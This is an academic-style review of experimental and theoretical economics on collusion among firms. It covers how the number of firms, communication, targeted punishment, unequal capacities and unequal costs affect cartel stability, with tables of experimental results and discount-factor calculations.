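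In their theory of strategic uncertainty, a player should cooperate if the probability that each rival will cooperate is at or above a threshold. With the experiment's basic payoffs, this threshold is 0.2% in pairs, 12% in groups of four and 45% in groups of nine, assuming that rivals can respond to a defection within a tenth of a second. If they need a full second, the thresholds are about 2%, 26% and 60%. Either way, the theory correctly predicts that larger groups cooperate less, but the gradual rise in the thresholds does not explain why full cooperation nearly vanishes between three players and four.

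The effect of group size also depended on the payoffs. When the experimenters raised the reward for a lone defector from 18 to 22, cooperation fell in groups of every size, and the effect of group size was no longer statistically significant. When even pairs find it hard to cooperate, cooperation can't fall much further in larger groups.

In another version, participants could choose any degree of cooperation on a slider instead of choosing between full cooperation and none. Cooperation was far lower than with two options. Players could start with a small concession and raise it if others followed, but too few were willing to take the first step. Group size mattered much less in this version, and with the basic payoffs its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

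The slider version makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. Firms in a Cournot market also choose from a range of outputs, so they too can hold back a little or a lot. In both cases average cooperation was low in pairs, and adding players made little difference. Group size had a strong effect where players faced an all-or-nothing choice and pairs often cooperated. This suggests that the number of firms matters most when they have a clear common option to agree on, though the two experiments were not designed to be compared in this way. One used market payoffs and a fixed number of rounds, while the other used abstract payoffs and a random ending. Engel left such abstract games out of his meta-analysis because he and a co-author had found that people cooperate less when they know they are competing in a market.

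### What is left of the number effect

Together, the Cournot experiments show that part of what economists call less collusion in larger groups is production above the Cournot level. The table shows output relative to that level in four settings.

| Setting | 2 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 rounds, standard market | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 1,200 periods, profit formula unknown (last 400) | 0.89 | 1.12 |
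| 20 rounds, standard market | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| 20 rounds, incentives held constant | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the duopolies collude and the groups of four play roughly as theory predicts. In the third row, the duopolies do not collude on average, and the whole difference arises because groups of four produce far more than is in their interest. Hanaki and Masiliūnas can reproduce this with a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but make mistakes. Firms could choose any output from 0 to 50. With four firms, the Cournot output is 16, which leaves much more room for mistakes above it than below. With two firms, it is 26.7, and the mistakes roughly cancel out. With a single error rate for both group sizes, the model predicts ratios of 1.00 and 1.29, close to the observed 1.02 and 1.30. The good match is not surprising, because the error rate is close to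 the one that best fits these data, but the model shows that an effect of the number of firms can appear without anyone trying to collude.

The dispute over the cause matters less for a merger between firms that sell the same product, because going from four firms to three automatically raises the Friedman index. An authority that counts firms and one that measures incentives would therefore both expect more collusion. The cause matters more when a merger reduces the number of firms without changing the gains from colluding. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's results suggest that such a merger would do little harm, while those of Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that it could still help firms trust each other, at least if only two or three remain. In the 2022 version of their paper, Hanaki and Masiliūnas note that the UK competition authority had recently argued for more attention to coordinated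 effects (the increase in collusion that a merger causes), partly because of experimental evidence.

The most recent work supports an effect of the number of firms, but it adds less new evidence than its publication dates suggest. Boczoń and colleagues (2024) compared groups of two, four and ten in a repeated dilemma and also found that strategic uncertainty matters for cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) collected their data in May 2019, a few months after the French sessions. All the experiments with constant incentives used one-off groups of volunteers playing for small sums, and none gave groups of four the same incentives as groups of two.

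There is strong evidence that two firms collude tacitly more often than four in a standard market, weaker evidence that three do so more often than four, and mixed evidence on whether the number of firms matters once incentives are equal. Even the strongest finding depends on the firms being unable to communicate. When Fonseca and colleagues let participants exchange written messages, the number of firms no longer had a significant effect on the outcome.

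## What talking and targeted punishment do for larger groups

Participants in most of the experiments so far could not talk to each other, but cartel members can, and so could AI labs negotiating a restraint agreement. In experiments that allow communication, groups of four, six and even eight firms have colluded, but results are mixed on whether larger groups still collude less successfully than smaller ones.

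### Talking in Bertrand markets

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, ran Bertrand markets with two, four, six and eight firms, six markets of each size. Each market had 300 buyers who would pay up to 100 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price served everyone. Participants could not communicate for the first 29 periods, but for the next 24 they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

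The table shows the average selling price after the first five periods. Because the highest possible price is 100 and costs are zero, the price is also the percentage of the joint monopoly profit that the firms earned. The last column shows the market's gain divided by the number of firms.

| Firms | Price without talk | Price with talk | Gain for the market | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
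| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.1 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 6.8 |

All 24 markets had higher prices when the firms could talk, and eight firms that talked did slightly better than two that could not. In strict theory, the eight firms should have been unable to sustain collusion, because eight Bertrand competitors need a discount factor of at least 0.875. The chance of another period served as the discount factor, and it was only 5/6, or about 0.83, after the 20th period of each phase.

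Prices fell as the number of firms rose, with or without talk, but talking raised market profits most with four firms. Duopolies had less to gain because they already earned half of the monopoly profit without talking. Markets with four, six or eight firms all earned almost nothing without talking, but agreements broke down sooner with six or eight. Once all firms charged 100, they kept that price for an average of 16 periods with four firms, about 11 with two and about 4 with six or eight.

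The peak at four firms is uncertain. The gain was larger with four firms than with two, but only at borderline significance (p = 0.055), and the gains with six and eight did not differ significantly from the gain with two. The peak also applies only to the gain for the market as a whole. Fonseca and Normann find that four-firm markets would form cartels most often if the expected fine were half the monopoly profit. But if a competition authority fined every firm the same amount, duopolists would have the most reason to risk forming a cartel, because the gain per firm falls steadily as firms are added.

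### Talking in Cournot markets

*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a similar comparison in Cournot markets, with the same demand and cost as the experiment by Huck and colleagues. Each group could chat either throughout its 24 periods or not at all. The table gives the firms' joint profit as a percentage of the monopoly profit, calculated from the reported averages.

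| Firms | Without talk | With talk | Gain for the market | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3 | 99.1 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 97.4 | 34.3 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 40.2 | 93.6 | 53.4 | 8.9 |

Here talking led to almost full collusion at every group size. Firms' combined profit without talking shrinks as their number grows, so their combined gain from talking rises. Two firms gain little from talking, since even the Cournot equilibrium gives them 89% of the monopoly profit.

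Fonseca and colleagues suggest that groups that talk do better in Cournot markets because a deviation does less harm to the other firms. With four firms, each firm that keeps to the agreement still earns 383 instead of 613 when a rival makes its most profitable deviation, whereas in a Bertrand market it would earn nothing. A firm that is unsure of its rivals therefore risks less by colluding, which matters more in a larger group, where it has to trust more of them. The Cournot firms also needed less patience. With six firms, the critical discount factor is 0.67, well below the 0.83 implied by the chance of another period.

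The Cournot firms had to work out the best joint output before they could collude, and it is less obvious than a price of 100. The messages suggest that talking helped with this. The number 25 was especially common in the duopolies' messages, 12 in the four-firm markets and 8 in the six-firm markets. These are, to within a fraction, the outputs per firm that maximise joint profit.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether communication has more effect in larger groups. *Pre-play communication in Cournot competition*, an early version of the study that Waichman and colleagues published in 2014, reported a larger effect with two firms than with three, whereas Fonseca and colleagues found that the effect grew with the number of firms. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of dilemma experiments supports Fonseca and colleagues' finding, although it included few large groups.

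### What the firms need to say

Talking could help firms collude because it lets them agree on a plan, or because people dislike breaking their word. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a two-period game for pairs to find out which messages matter. In the first period, each player earns 60 if both charge the high price, but a player who undercuts with the medium price earns 114. In the second period, each player earns 120 if both choose high, 90 if both choose medium and 30 if both choose low, and neither player can gain by switching alone from any of these outcomes.

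A player who undercuts in the first period therefore gains 54. If the other player responds by moving from high to medium in the second period, the cheater loses only 30, which is too little to deter cheating. If the other player moves to low instead, the cheater loses 90, which is enough. To collude, the players need a shared understanding that cheating leads to low prices and honesty to high ones.

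Without communication, collusion quickly collapsed. It also collapsed when players could only choose from a fixed list of messages, even if the list included threats, because they chose punishments that were too mild. With free chat before the game, collusion dipped and then recovered. Players who sent a threat harsh enough to deter cheating were 40% less likely to cheat, and those who received one were 26% less likely. Promises reduced the sender's cheating by 19% but did not reduce the receiver's.

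Cooper and Kühn also let some pairs chat between the two periods. In theory, the chance to renegotiate should have destroyed collusion in their game. Players did talk each other out of punishments, yet these pairs colluded more than any others, probably because players who had been cheated often used the second chat to reproach the cheater. *Credible communication and cooperation*, an experiment with another two-stage game, found instead that messages before play had less effect when players could also talk between the stages, as the theory predicts. Whether further talks weaken an agreement may therefore depend on how much people mind being reproached.

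Price announcements help firms collude much less than conversation does. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, non-binding announcements helped firms reach a high price only in duopolies of similar firms.

The larger groups in Fonseca and Normann's markets used threats less than Cooper and Kühn's results might suggest. Most groups settled on a price of 100 at once, and the few threats often came only after a firm had cheated. The participants talked mainly to settle disputes. In 19 cases a firm undercut an agreed price of 100 by one, and in eight of them the price did not fall further in the next period. In some groups, firms instead took turns charging 99 while the others charged 100, and no firm ever broke such an arrangement.

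### Punishing one firm instead of the whole market

One of the eight-firm markets shows how hard it is to discipline a single cheat. The firms held a price of 100 for 12 periods, until firm A charged 99. Another firm threatened to start a price war, A apologised, and the group agreed to go back to 100. A then undercut again, and others followed. Three periods after the first deviation, two firms carried out the threat and charged zero. The price averaged 38 over the remaining seven periods, and firm A usually had the lowest price and so made the sales.

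Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) explain in *Institutional authority and collusion* that when firms punish by cutting prices or raising output, they hurt every firm in the market, so they cannot punish the deviating firm alone even if they all know who it is. In the €81 Cournot market from the earlier sections, a return to competition costs each of eight firms €121 per period, so seven-eighths of the damage falls on firms that kept to the agreement.

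Roux and Thöni (2015), in *Collusion among many firms*, tested Cournot markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without the option to punish a particular rival. Collusion declined as usual when firms were added without this option, but the option increased collusion at every market size. Among markets with more than two firms, the effect was stronger in larger ones. Roux and Thöni suggest that this could reverse the conventional view that fewer firms collude more easily.

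Larger groups might benefit more from targeted punishment because the number of possible punishers grows faster than the gain from deviating. In the €81 market, the best deviation from full collusion gains a firm €100 in one period with two firms, €225 with four and €306 with eight. If each rival can take money directly from the deviating firm, the only rival in a two-firm market has to take the full €100 to cancel the gain. With four firms, each of the three rivals has to take €75, and with eight firms, each of the seven has to take about €44.

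This assumes that every rival takes part in the punishment. If punishing is costly, each firm would rather leave it to the others, and this temptation also grows with the size of the group. The firms must also know who cheated. That was easy in Fonseca and Normann's markets, where every firm saw every price after each period, but it is harder when discounts are secret. Finally, Roux and Thöni gave their firms a way to punish a single rival, while real firms have to find one themselves.

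Some cartels have found ways to target punishment. *Hit where it hurts* examines an association of retail pharmaceutical traders in India that acted as a cartel. The association cut off supplies to members who defied it and refused to sell the products of manufacturers who broke its terms, choosing the region or product where the loss would hurt the target most. The "fighting ships" in the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case served a similar purpose. The reproaches in Cooper and Kühn's experiment were also targeted, since they hurt only the cheater and cost the sender nothing.

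### After the talking stops

Fonseca and Normann tested whether collusion survives without further talk by reversing the order for six more four-firm markets, which could chat in the first phase but not in the second. The average price was 89 while the firms could talk and 67 afterwards, although it drifted downwards. Four-firm markets that had never talked averaged 6. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because another six markets that could not talk in either phase averaged 3 in the first and 6 in the second.

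Courts can therefore underestimate the harm a cartel did if they compare its price with the price after it ended. In this experiment, that comparison would put the overcharge at 22, but the cartel price was 83 above what four firms charged without ever having talked. Prices after talk ended varied widely between the six markets, though (the standard deviation was 34), and Fonseca and Normann did not test the effect of ending talk in groups of other sizes. Prices may fall further in larger groups, whose agreements broke down sooner even while they could talk.

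### Students in one-hour sessions

Using students as participants is probably not the main weakness of these experiments. Waichman and colleagues tested both managers and students and found no difference between them when they could communicate freely. When participants had to use standardised messages, the managers produced less than the students, which means they colluded more.

The short sessions are a bigger concern. In Fonseca and Normann's eight-firm markets with chat, prices fell significantly over the 24 periods, so they might have fallen further in a longer session. The smaller markets showed no statistically significant decline. The experiments with 1,200 periods don't show whether prices would keep falling with chat, because their participants could not talk.

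Conditions in the two chat experiments by Fonseca and his co-authors were also unusually favourable to collusion. The firms were identical, saw one another's prices or outputs after every period, and did not risk a fine for talking. All the firms in a market also joined the same chat, so the experiments did not test whether some would rather stay out of a cartel and let the others hold back, as in Selten's model.

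## Unequal capacities

The firms in the experiments and most of the models so far were identical, but real rivals rarely are. Compte and colleagues analysed collusion between firms with different capacities. As before, each of M buyers wants one unit and will pay up to a maximum price, and production costs nothing. The n firms have capacities k₁ to kₙ, ordered from smallest to largest, with total K. Buyers go to the cheapest firm until it sells out and then to the next cheapest. K is larger than M, because otherwise every firm could sell its full capacity at the maximum price and would have no reason to collude.

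### What a price war costs the largest firm

A firm that undercuts sells its whole capacity for one period and then faces a price war. The war's cost to the firm depends on whether its rivals can serve all M buyers without it.

If the rivals of even the largest firm can supply all the buyers, a price war drives the price to zero. Set the maximum price at 1, and suppose a firm with capacity k sells to a buyers while it colludes. It earns C = a from colluding, D = k from undercutting the cartel and P = 0 in the price war, so its critical discount factor is 1 − a/k. Collusion holds only if the most tempted firm is patient enough, so it is easiest to sustain when every firm sells the same fraction of its capacity, M/K, where M is the number of buyers and K is total capacity. Every firm's critical discount factor is then 1 − M/K. With 300 buyers and a total capacity of 500, for example, it is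 0.40 whether the three firms have 167, 167 and 166 units or 200, 160 and 140.

The distribution of capacity does not matter in this case, except that a firm's capacity above M does not count, because no firm can sell to more buyers than there are. If M is 300, two firms with 400 units each count as having 300 each, which gives 1 − 300/600, or 0.50, the usual Bertrand result.

The result changes if the largest firm's rivals cannot serve every buyer. During a price war, the largest firm can leave the low-price sales to them, charge the maximum price and sell to the M − (K − kₙ) buyers they cannot supply. No punishment can push its profit below what it earns this way. If collusive sales are proportional to capacity and kₙ is no larger than M, the largest firm has C = kₙM/K, D = kₙ and P = M − K + kₙ. Then D − C = kₙ(K − M)/K and D − P = K − M, so the critical discount factor is kₙ/K, the largest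 firm's share of total capacity.

The smaller firms have the same critical discount factor as the largest. In a price war, the largest firm never sets a price at which selling its full capacity would earn less than serving the buyers its rivals cannot supply. The smaller firms can sell their full capacity by charging slightly less than the lowest price it would set, so their profit in a price war is proportional to their capacity. C and D are also proportional to capacity, so the ratio is the same for every firm.

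The critical discount factor kₙ/K does not depend on the number of buyers, M. If three firms have 134 units each, it is 0.33 for any number of buyers from 268 to 402. With fewer than 268 buyers, any two firms can serve the market, and the critical discount factor becomes 1 − M/K. It then rises as demand falls, which makes collusion harder.

### Four ways to divide the same capacity

Fonseca and Normann (2008), in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, used this model to compare four markets. Each had a total capacity of 402 and 300 buyers who would pay up to 100. The largest firm's rivals could not serve all the buyers in any of the markets. The profits in the table follow from the formulas above.

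| Capacities | Largest firm's profit, colluding | Undercutting | In a price war | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 10,000 | 13,400 | 3,200 | 0.33 |
| 160-134-108 | 11,940 | 16,000 | 5,800 | 0.40 |
| 201-201 | 15,000 | 20,100 | 9,900 | 0.50 |
| 268-134 | 20,000 | 26,800 | 16,600 | 0.67 |

Undercutting raises the largest firm's profit by 34% in all four markets, but the markets differ in how much that firm loses in the price war that follows. A firm with 134 units and two equal rivals loses 68% of its collusive profit in each period of the war, because its rivals leave it only 32 buyers. A firm with 268 units loses only 17%, because its single rival leaves it 166.

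Three equal firms should therefore collude more easily than two. In the earlier example with firms of 34 units, an extra firm added capacity, but here three firms share the same total capacity that two had. When any n − 1 of n equal firms lack the capacity to serve the whole market, the critical discount factor is 1/n, which falls as n rises. Fonseca and Normann (2013), in *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, call this result "apparently counterintuitive" and note that Kai-Uwe Kühn also found it.

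The model also conflicts with how authorities normally interpret the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration equal to the sum of the squared percentage market shares. They take a higher HHI as a sign of weaker competition. Calculated from capacity shares, the HHI rises down the table from 3,333 to 5,556, but in this model collusion becomes harder at each step.

A cartel might keep its largest member loyal by giving it more than its proportional share. In the 268-134 market, raising the large firm's sales from 200 buyers to 210 lowers its critical discount factor from 0.67 to 0.57, but leaves the small firm with 90 buyers and raises its critical discount factor to 0.86. A harsher punishment for the small firm could offset this, but the large firm would have to keep its price very low to carry it out, and Compte and colleagues expect that a large firm might refuse. They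 proved most of their results only for agreements with fixed market shares, but found that equal capacities still favor collusion most under more general agreements when total capacity is small.

### When capacity is far above demand

Some inequality makes collusion easier if there are at least three firms and their total capacity is more than twice the number of buyers. The table shows a market with 300 buyers and three firms whose total capacity is 900.

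| Capacities | Capacity that counts | Can the two small firms serve everyone? | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-300-300 | 900 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 400-250-250 | 800 | Yes | 0.63 |
| 600-150-150 | 600 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 700-100-100 | 500 | No | 0.60 |
| 800-50-50 | 400 | No | 0.75 |

Moving capacity from the two small firms to the large one at first reduces what the small firms can gain by undercutting. It does not increase what the large firm can gain, because the large firm can already serve every buyer. The small firms can still serve the whole market together, so a price war still eliminates all profit. Collusion is easiest when the small firms together have exactly enough capacity to serve every buyer. If they have less, the large firm keeps the buyers they cannot serve in a price war, and further inequality makes collusion harder.

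Capacity sometimes exceeds demand by this much. Compte and colleagues estimate that the three main producers of bottled water in France could supply more than three times the market's sales when Nestlé bid for Perrier in 1992. An authority therefore has to compare the small firms' combined capacity with demand to judge whether unequal capacities help or hinder collusion.

### The four markets in the laboratory

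Fonseca and Normann had 60 participants play in six markets of each of the four types. Each participant played one firm against the same rivals for at least 30 periods. From then on, the game continued with probability 5/6 after each period. Participants could not communicate, but saw every firm's price after each period.

In a one-off game with these capacities, no fixed set of prices is an equilibrium. If the firms all charge a low price, one of them does better by charging 100 and selling to the leftover buyers, but once it does, its rivals have reason to raise their prices to just below 100. In equilibrium, each firm varies its price unpredictably, and the average price is the competitive price in the table. This price rises with the capacity of the largest firm, so the one-off game and the theory of collusion give opposite rankings of the four markets. The observed prices are averages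 from the 11th period on, weighted by sales.

| Capacities | Critical discount factor | Competitive price | Observed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 0.33 | 32.00 | 64.69 |
| 160-134-108 | 0.40 | 47.91 | 43.56 |
| 201-201 | 0.50 | 66.00 | 78.44 |
| 268-134 | 0.67 | 83.00 | 73.39 |

Across the four markets, unequal capacities lowered prices by about 12, and having two firms instead of three raised them by about 20. Both effects were statistically significant. The theory of collusion therefore correctly predicted the effect of inequality but not that of the number of firms, and the reverse was true of the one-off game. A merger of two of the three equal firms would turn the 134-134-134 market into a 268-134 market. The price was about 9 higher in the 268-134 market, but the difference was not significant because the two effects worked against each other.

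The theory predicts the direction of the inequality effect better than its size. With three firms, making capacities unequal raised the critical discount factor by only 0.07, yet the average price fell by 21. With two firms, the critical discount factor rose by 0.17 but the price fell by only 5, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

It is also doubtful that firms in the equal markets were colluding. All the firms charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never in two periods running. Fonseca and Normann found that Edgeworth cycles explained prices better in their 2013 experiment, which gave two or three equal firms various amounts of capacity. In such a cycle, each firm slightly undercuts the highest price that a rival charged in the previous period, until the price is so low that serving the leftover buyers at 100 is more profitable. The firms then return to 100 and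 start again. The average price is halfway between that lowest price and 100. For the 2008 markets, this is about 62 with three equal firms and 75 with two, close to the observed 65 and 78. The effect of the number of firms in these markets may therefore have nothing to do with collusion. There were signs of tacit collusion in the 2013 experiment only in duopolies with little spare capacity, which is further evidence against the prediction that three firms collude more easily.

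The low prices in the unequal markets are harder to explain without collusion, because the one-off game and the cycles (68 with three unequal firms and 81 with two) both imply that inequality should raise prices. But the participants did not behave quite as Compte and colleagues' argument requires. In the 268-134 market, the large firm should charge 100 half the time in the one-off equilibrium, because it can rely on leftover buyers, but it did so only 11% of the time. In the 160-134-108 market, more than a third of prices were outside the range of the one-off equilibrium. Some of the gap between equal and unequal markets may therefore come from ill-judged price cuts.

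Patience cannot explain the gap, since every critical discount factor in the table is below 5/6, or 0.83. Another possible explanation is that firms with small capacities risk more by trusting their rivals. In the equal markets, a firm that charges 100 while its rivals undercut it earns the same as its expected profit under competition (3,200 with three firms and 9,900 with two), so it loses nothing if an attempt to collude fails. When undercut in this way, the small firm in the 268-134 market earns 3,200, compared with 8,300 under competition, and the smallest firm in the 160-134-108 market earns 600, compared with 3,915. The experiment did not separate this risk from the difficulty of punishing a large firm.

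### When firms see only their own sales

The participants in these markets saw one another's prices, but many real suppliers negotiate prices privately. *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) keeps the buyers and capacities of Compte and colleagues' model, but assumes that each firm sees only its own price and sales and that the number of buyers varies unpredictably within a known range. Firms therefore face Stigler's problem of telling cheating from weak demand.

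Even so, firms can sometimes detect every deviation. Suppose that at least 300 buyers come to the 134-134-134 market in each period. If all the firms charge the same price, each sells at least 100 units, so a firm that sells fewer knows that someone has cheated. If one firm undercuts, it sells 134 and the other two split the rest, which leaves them with fewer than 100 each unless at least 334 buyers come. The firms therefore detect every deviation if the number of buyers always stays below 334.

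With capacities of 160, 134 and 108, the limit falls from 334 buyers to 327. Cheating by the smallest firm is the hardest to detect, because that firm can take only a few customers from each rival, which leaves the rivals with sales much like those they would make if demand were slightly weak. If the number of buyers can exceed the limit, some price wars will start even though no firm has cheated, as in Green and Porter's model.

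The next table applies Garrod and Olczak's formulas to the four markets when the number of buyers is equally likely to be anywhere between 300 and 340. The average price includes periods of price war, and the maximum is again 100.

| Capacities | Chance that weak demand starts a price war, per collusive period | Critical discount factor | Average price under collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134-134-134 | 23% | 0.43 | 93 |
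| 160-134-108 | 43% | 0.70 | 81 |
| 201-201 | 0% | 0.50 | 100 |
| 268-134 | 23% | 0.86 | 93 |

Collusion is harder when the largest firm is larger or the smallest firm is smaller. The 268-134 market has as many accidental price wars as the 134-134-134 market because its smallest firm is the same size, but its critical discount factor is twice as high because its largest firm is harder to punish. The smallest firm in the 160-134-108 market is slightly smaller, which nearly doubles the chance of an accidental price war. The sizes of the firms in between do not matter. Garrod and Olczak note that Vasconcelos (2005) found both effects earlier in a model where firms see everything but capacity affects their costs.

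Their model has two restrictive assumptions. First, a firm that undercuts serves every buyer who comes, up to its capacity, so it cannot hide its price cut by offering it to only a few. They think this fits companies whose senior managers set the collusive price while sales staff, unaware of the collusion, sell as much as they can. They report that their main results still hold if firms can limit their sales somewhat, provided this is harder for larger firms. Second, the smallest firm's rivals cannot serve all the buyers even when demand is weakest, which rules out very small firms.

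In this model, unequal capacities can prevent collusion and still leave buyers paying more. Suppose the number of buyers varies between 300 and 350. Three equal firms can still collude, but price wars are so frequent that the average price is only 78. If two of them merge, the resulting firms have capacities of 268 and 134 and cannot sustain collusion. Yet the competitive price averages 88, because the large firm can charge the maximum price to the buyers the small firm cannot serve. This result matters for merger remedies that even out capacities.

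Firms could avoid accidental price wars by secretly sharing their sales figures, but that would make them an illegal cartel. A follow-up study, *Explicit vs Tacit Collusion: The Effects of Firm Numbers and Asymmetries* (Garrod and Olczak, 2018), found that illegal cartels are least likely in markets with a few equal firms, because tacit collusion already works relatively well there. The presence of a few similar firms would then suggest a risk of tacit collusion, but would be of little help to prosecutors looking for cartels.

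In all these models, firms of every size earn most when all charge the maximum price, so they agree on that target. Unequal capacities affect only whether they can enforce that price. When costs differ, firms also disagree about the target, as *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) explains.

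## Unequal costs and the division of the gains

Firms with different costs prefer different prices, and they also have to decide which of them gives up sales. Suppose in the €81 market one firm produces at €1 a unit and the other at €11. On its own, the low-cost firm would charge €41 and the high-cost firm €46. This disagreement is minor, because if the firms split sales equally, moving from €41 to €46 lowers the low-cost firm's profit by €12.50 a period and raises the other's by the same amount.

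The division of sales matters more. The table shows three outcomes when the firms choose quantities.

| Outcome | Low-cost firm's output | High-cost firm's output | Price | Low-cost firm's profit | High-cost firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot competition | 30 | 20 | €31 | €900 | €400 |
| Both cut output | 23 | 14 | €44 | €989 | €462 |
| Only the low-cost firm produces | 40 | 0 | €41 | €1,600 | €0 |

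The firms earn most together if the high-cost firm stops producing, because each of its units costs €10 more than its rival's. But it would then give up a profit of €400 a period, so it will agree only if its rival pays it. Competition law generally forbids such side payments. With one, the firms could together earn €300 more than under competition. The second row, which needs no payment, gives them €151 more. Two firms that both had unit costs of €1 would gain €178. Unequal costs therefore raise the gain from collusion if the firms can pay each other and reduce it if they cannot.

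### Which firm cheats first

Firms with unequal costs don't always disagree about price. Suppose two firms in Bertrand competition face 100 buyers who each want one unit and will pay up to €10, so both firms want to charge €10. The low-cost firm produces at €2 a unit and the high-cost firm at €4. If they share the buyers equally, the low-cost firm earns €400 and the high-cost firm €300, and each can double its profit for one period by undercutting the other.

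In the price war that follows cheating, the low-cost firm charges just under €4, serves the whole market and earns €200 a period, while its rival earns nothing. The high-cost firm's critical discount factor is (600 − 300)/600, or 0.50, as with equal costs. The low-cost firm's is (800 − 400)/(800 − 200), or 0.67, so it is the first to lose its incentive to collude as the firms become less patient.

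Giving the low-cost firm more buyers makes it less likely to cheat but makes its rival more likely to. If the low-cost firm serves a share α of the buyers, its critical discount factor is (800 − 800α)/600 and its rival's is α. The two are equal when α is 0.57, and no division of the buyers can sustain collusion at a discount factor below 0.57. Ivaldi and colleagues make the general point that the best division gives the low-cost firm as large a share as its rival will accept.

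| High-cost firm's unit cost | Critical discount factor, equal split | Critical discount factor, best split | Low-cost firm's share in the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| €4 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 57% |
| €6 | Collusion impossible | 0.67 | 67% |
| €8 | Collusion impossible | 0.80 | 80% |

Once the high-cost firm's unit cost exceeds €6, the low-cost firm earns more from a price war than from half of the collusive market. With a 10% annual interest rate and prices set once a year, an equal split sustains collusion until that cost reaches about €5.60, whereas the best split sustains it until about €9.20. The firms' ability to agree on an unequal split therefore matters more than the cost gap. Cartel members can negotiate a split of 67 to 33, but firms that never talk have no obvious reason to settle on it.

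### Capital, quality, product range and patience

The low-cost firm is not always the main threat to collusion. *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (Vasconcelos, 2005) models firms that choose quantities and own different shares of an asset, such as capital, that affects their marginal costs. In this model, the smallest firm is tempted to cheat on the agreement, and the largest is tempted to abandon the punishment for cheating.

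Suppose a firm with a share k of the industry's capital pays q²/(2k) to make q units, demand is linear, and the firms divide the joint monopoly output in proportion to capital. A firm with 80% of the capital can then raise its one-period profit by only 0.5% by producing more, because the extra output lowers the price on its own large sales. A firm with 20% can raise its profit by 15%.

In a punishment the incentives are reversed, and the large firm has the most to gain from abandoning one aimed at another firm. Suppose the two firms overproduce until they supply 90% of what buyers would take for free, and both lose money. If the small firm stops overproducing, the large one still supplies 72%, so the price stays low. If the large firm stops, the small one supplies only 18%, so the large firm can profit from a much higher price.

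Rothschild (1999) also studied firms that choose quantities, but assumed that they punish cheating with a grim trigger. He found that a cartel's stability may depend crucially on the firms' relative efficiency, and that firms are less likely to maximise joint profit as their costs diverge.

Kühn (2004) studied firms that sell different numbers of products and also found that inequality hinders collusion. Suppose a market has ten equally similar products, of which one firm owns eight and its rival two. If the small firm cuts the price of one product, eight-ninths of the customers who switch to it come from the large firm. If the large firm does the same, only two-ninths come from the small firm, and the rest were already buying the large firm's other products. The small firm therefore gains more from a price cut on any one product.

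Differences in quality work much like differences in cost, because a firm with a better product can charge more at the same cost. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that the high-quality firm gains more from cheating and has less to fear from retaliation. Other models disagree about which firm has the strongest incentive to deviate. *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (2018) contrasts Häckner (1994), in which it is the high-quality firm, with Symeonidis (1999), in which it is the low-quality firm.

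Differences in patience need not hinder collusion. In Bertrand competition between firms with equal costs, a firm with discount factor δ keeps to the agreement if it gets at least 1 − δ of the sales. Three firms with discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 need 10%, 10% and 70%. These shares add up to 90%, so the firms can collude, although the impatient firm would undercut the others if sales were split equally. In general, n firms can collude if their average discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, however unequal they are. If they can only split sales equally, even the least patient firm must have a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n. Harrington (1989) analysed such differences and related them to the firms' bargaining power. The least patient firm gets the largest share, so each firm has reason to appear impatient, and its rivals cannot easily check whether it is.

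### Can a high-cost firm punish a low-cost one?

In the worked example, the price after a deviation falls only to the high-cost firm's unit cost. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, an earlier version of an article published in 2011, argues that the firms can threaten a harsher punishment. With unit costs of €1 and €11, the high-cost firm can respond to cheating by charging €1 itself. Its rival then has to charge €1 as well to keep its customers, and earns nothing. The high-cost firm loses nothing as long as every buyer goes to its rival.

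If the firms can make this threat, the low-cost firm has no more to gain from cheating than its rival. The firms can then split the market equally and sustain any price up to €41 at a discount factor of 0.50, as with equal costs. Ivaldi and colleagues allow for this possibility in a footnote.

The obvious objection is that no sensible firm would offer to sell at €1 what costs it €11 to make. It would lose €10 on each unit it sold, and it would never do better at €1 than at €11. Miklós-Thal has two replies. With three or more firms, the punishers can take turns charging the low price, so none of them has to charge it in every period. With two, the high-cost firm has to price below its cost only during a first phase, and is then rewarded with a return to collusion. Both plans are harder to coordinate than a return to competition. A cartel might manage this, but firms that collude tacitly would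 find it much harder.

Even with the harsh threat, cost differences make it harder for the firms to reach an efficient agreement, meaning one that they could not change without making one of them worse off. Unless the low-cost firm makes all the sales, such an agreement sets a price above €41, the price that firm prefers. The low-cost firm then gains from cheating in two ways, by taking its rival's customers and by returning to its preferred price. Miklós-Thal therefore finds that the firms need a discount factor above 0.50 to reach an efficient agreement. In the €81 market the threshold is only slightly higher than that, at 0.501 if the high-cost firm's unit cost is €11 and 0.506 if it is €21.

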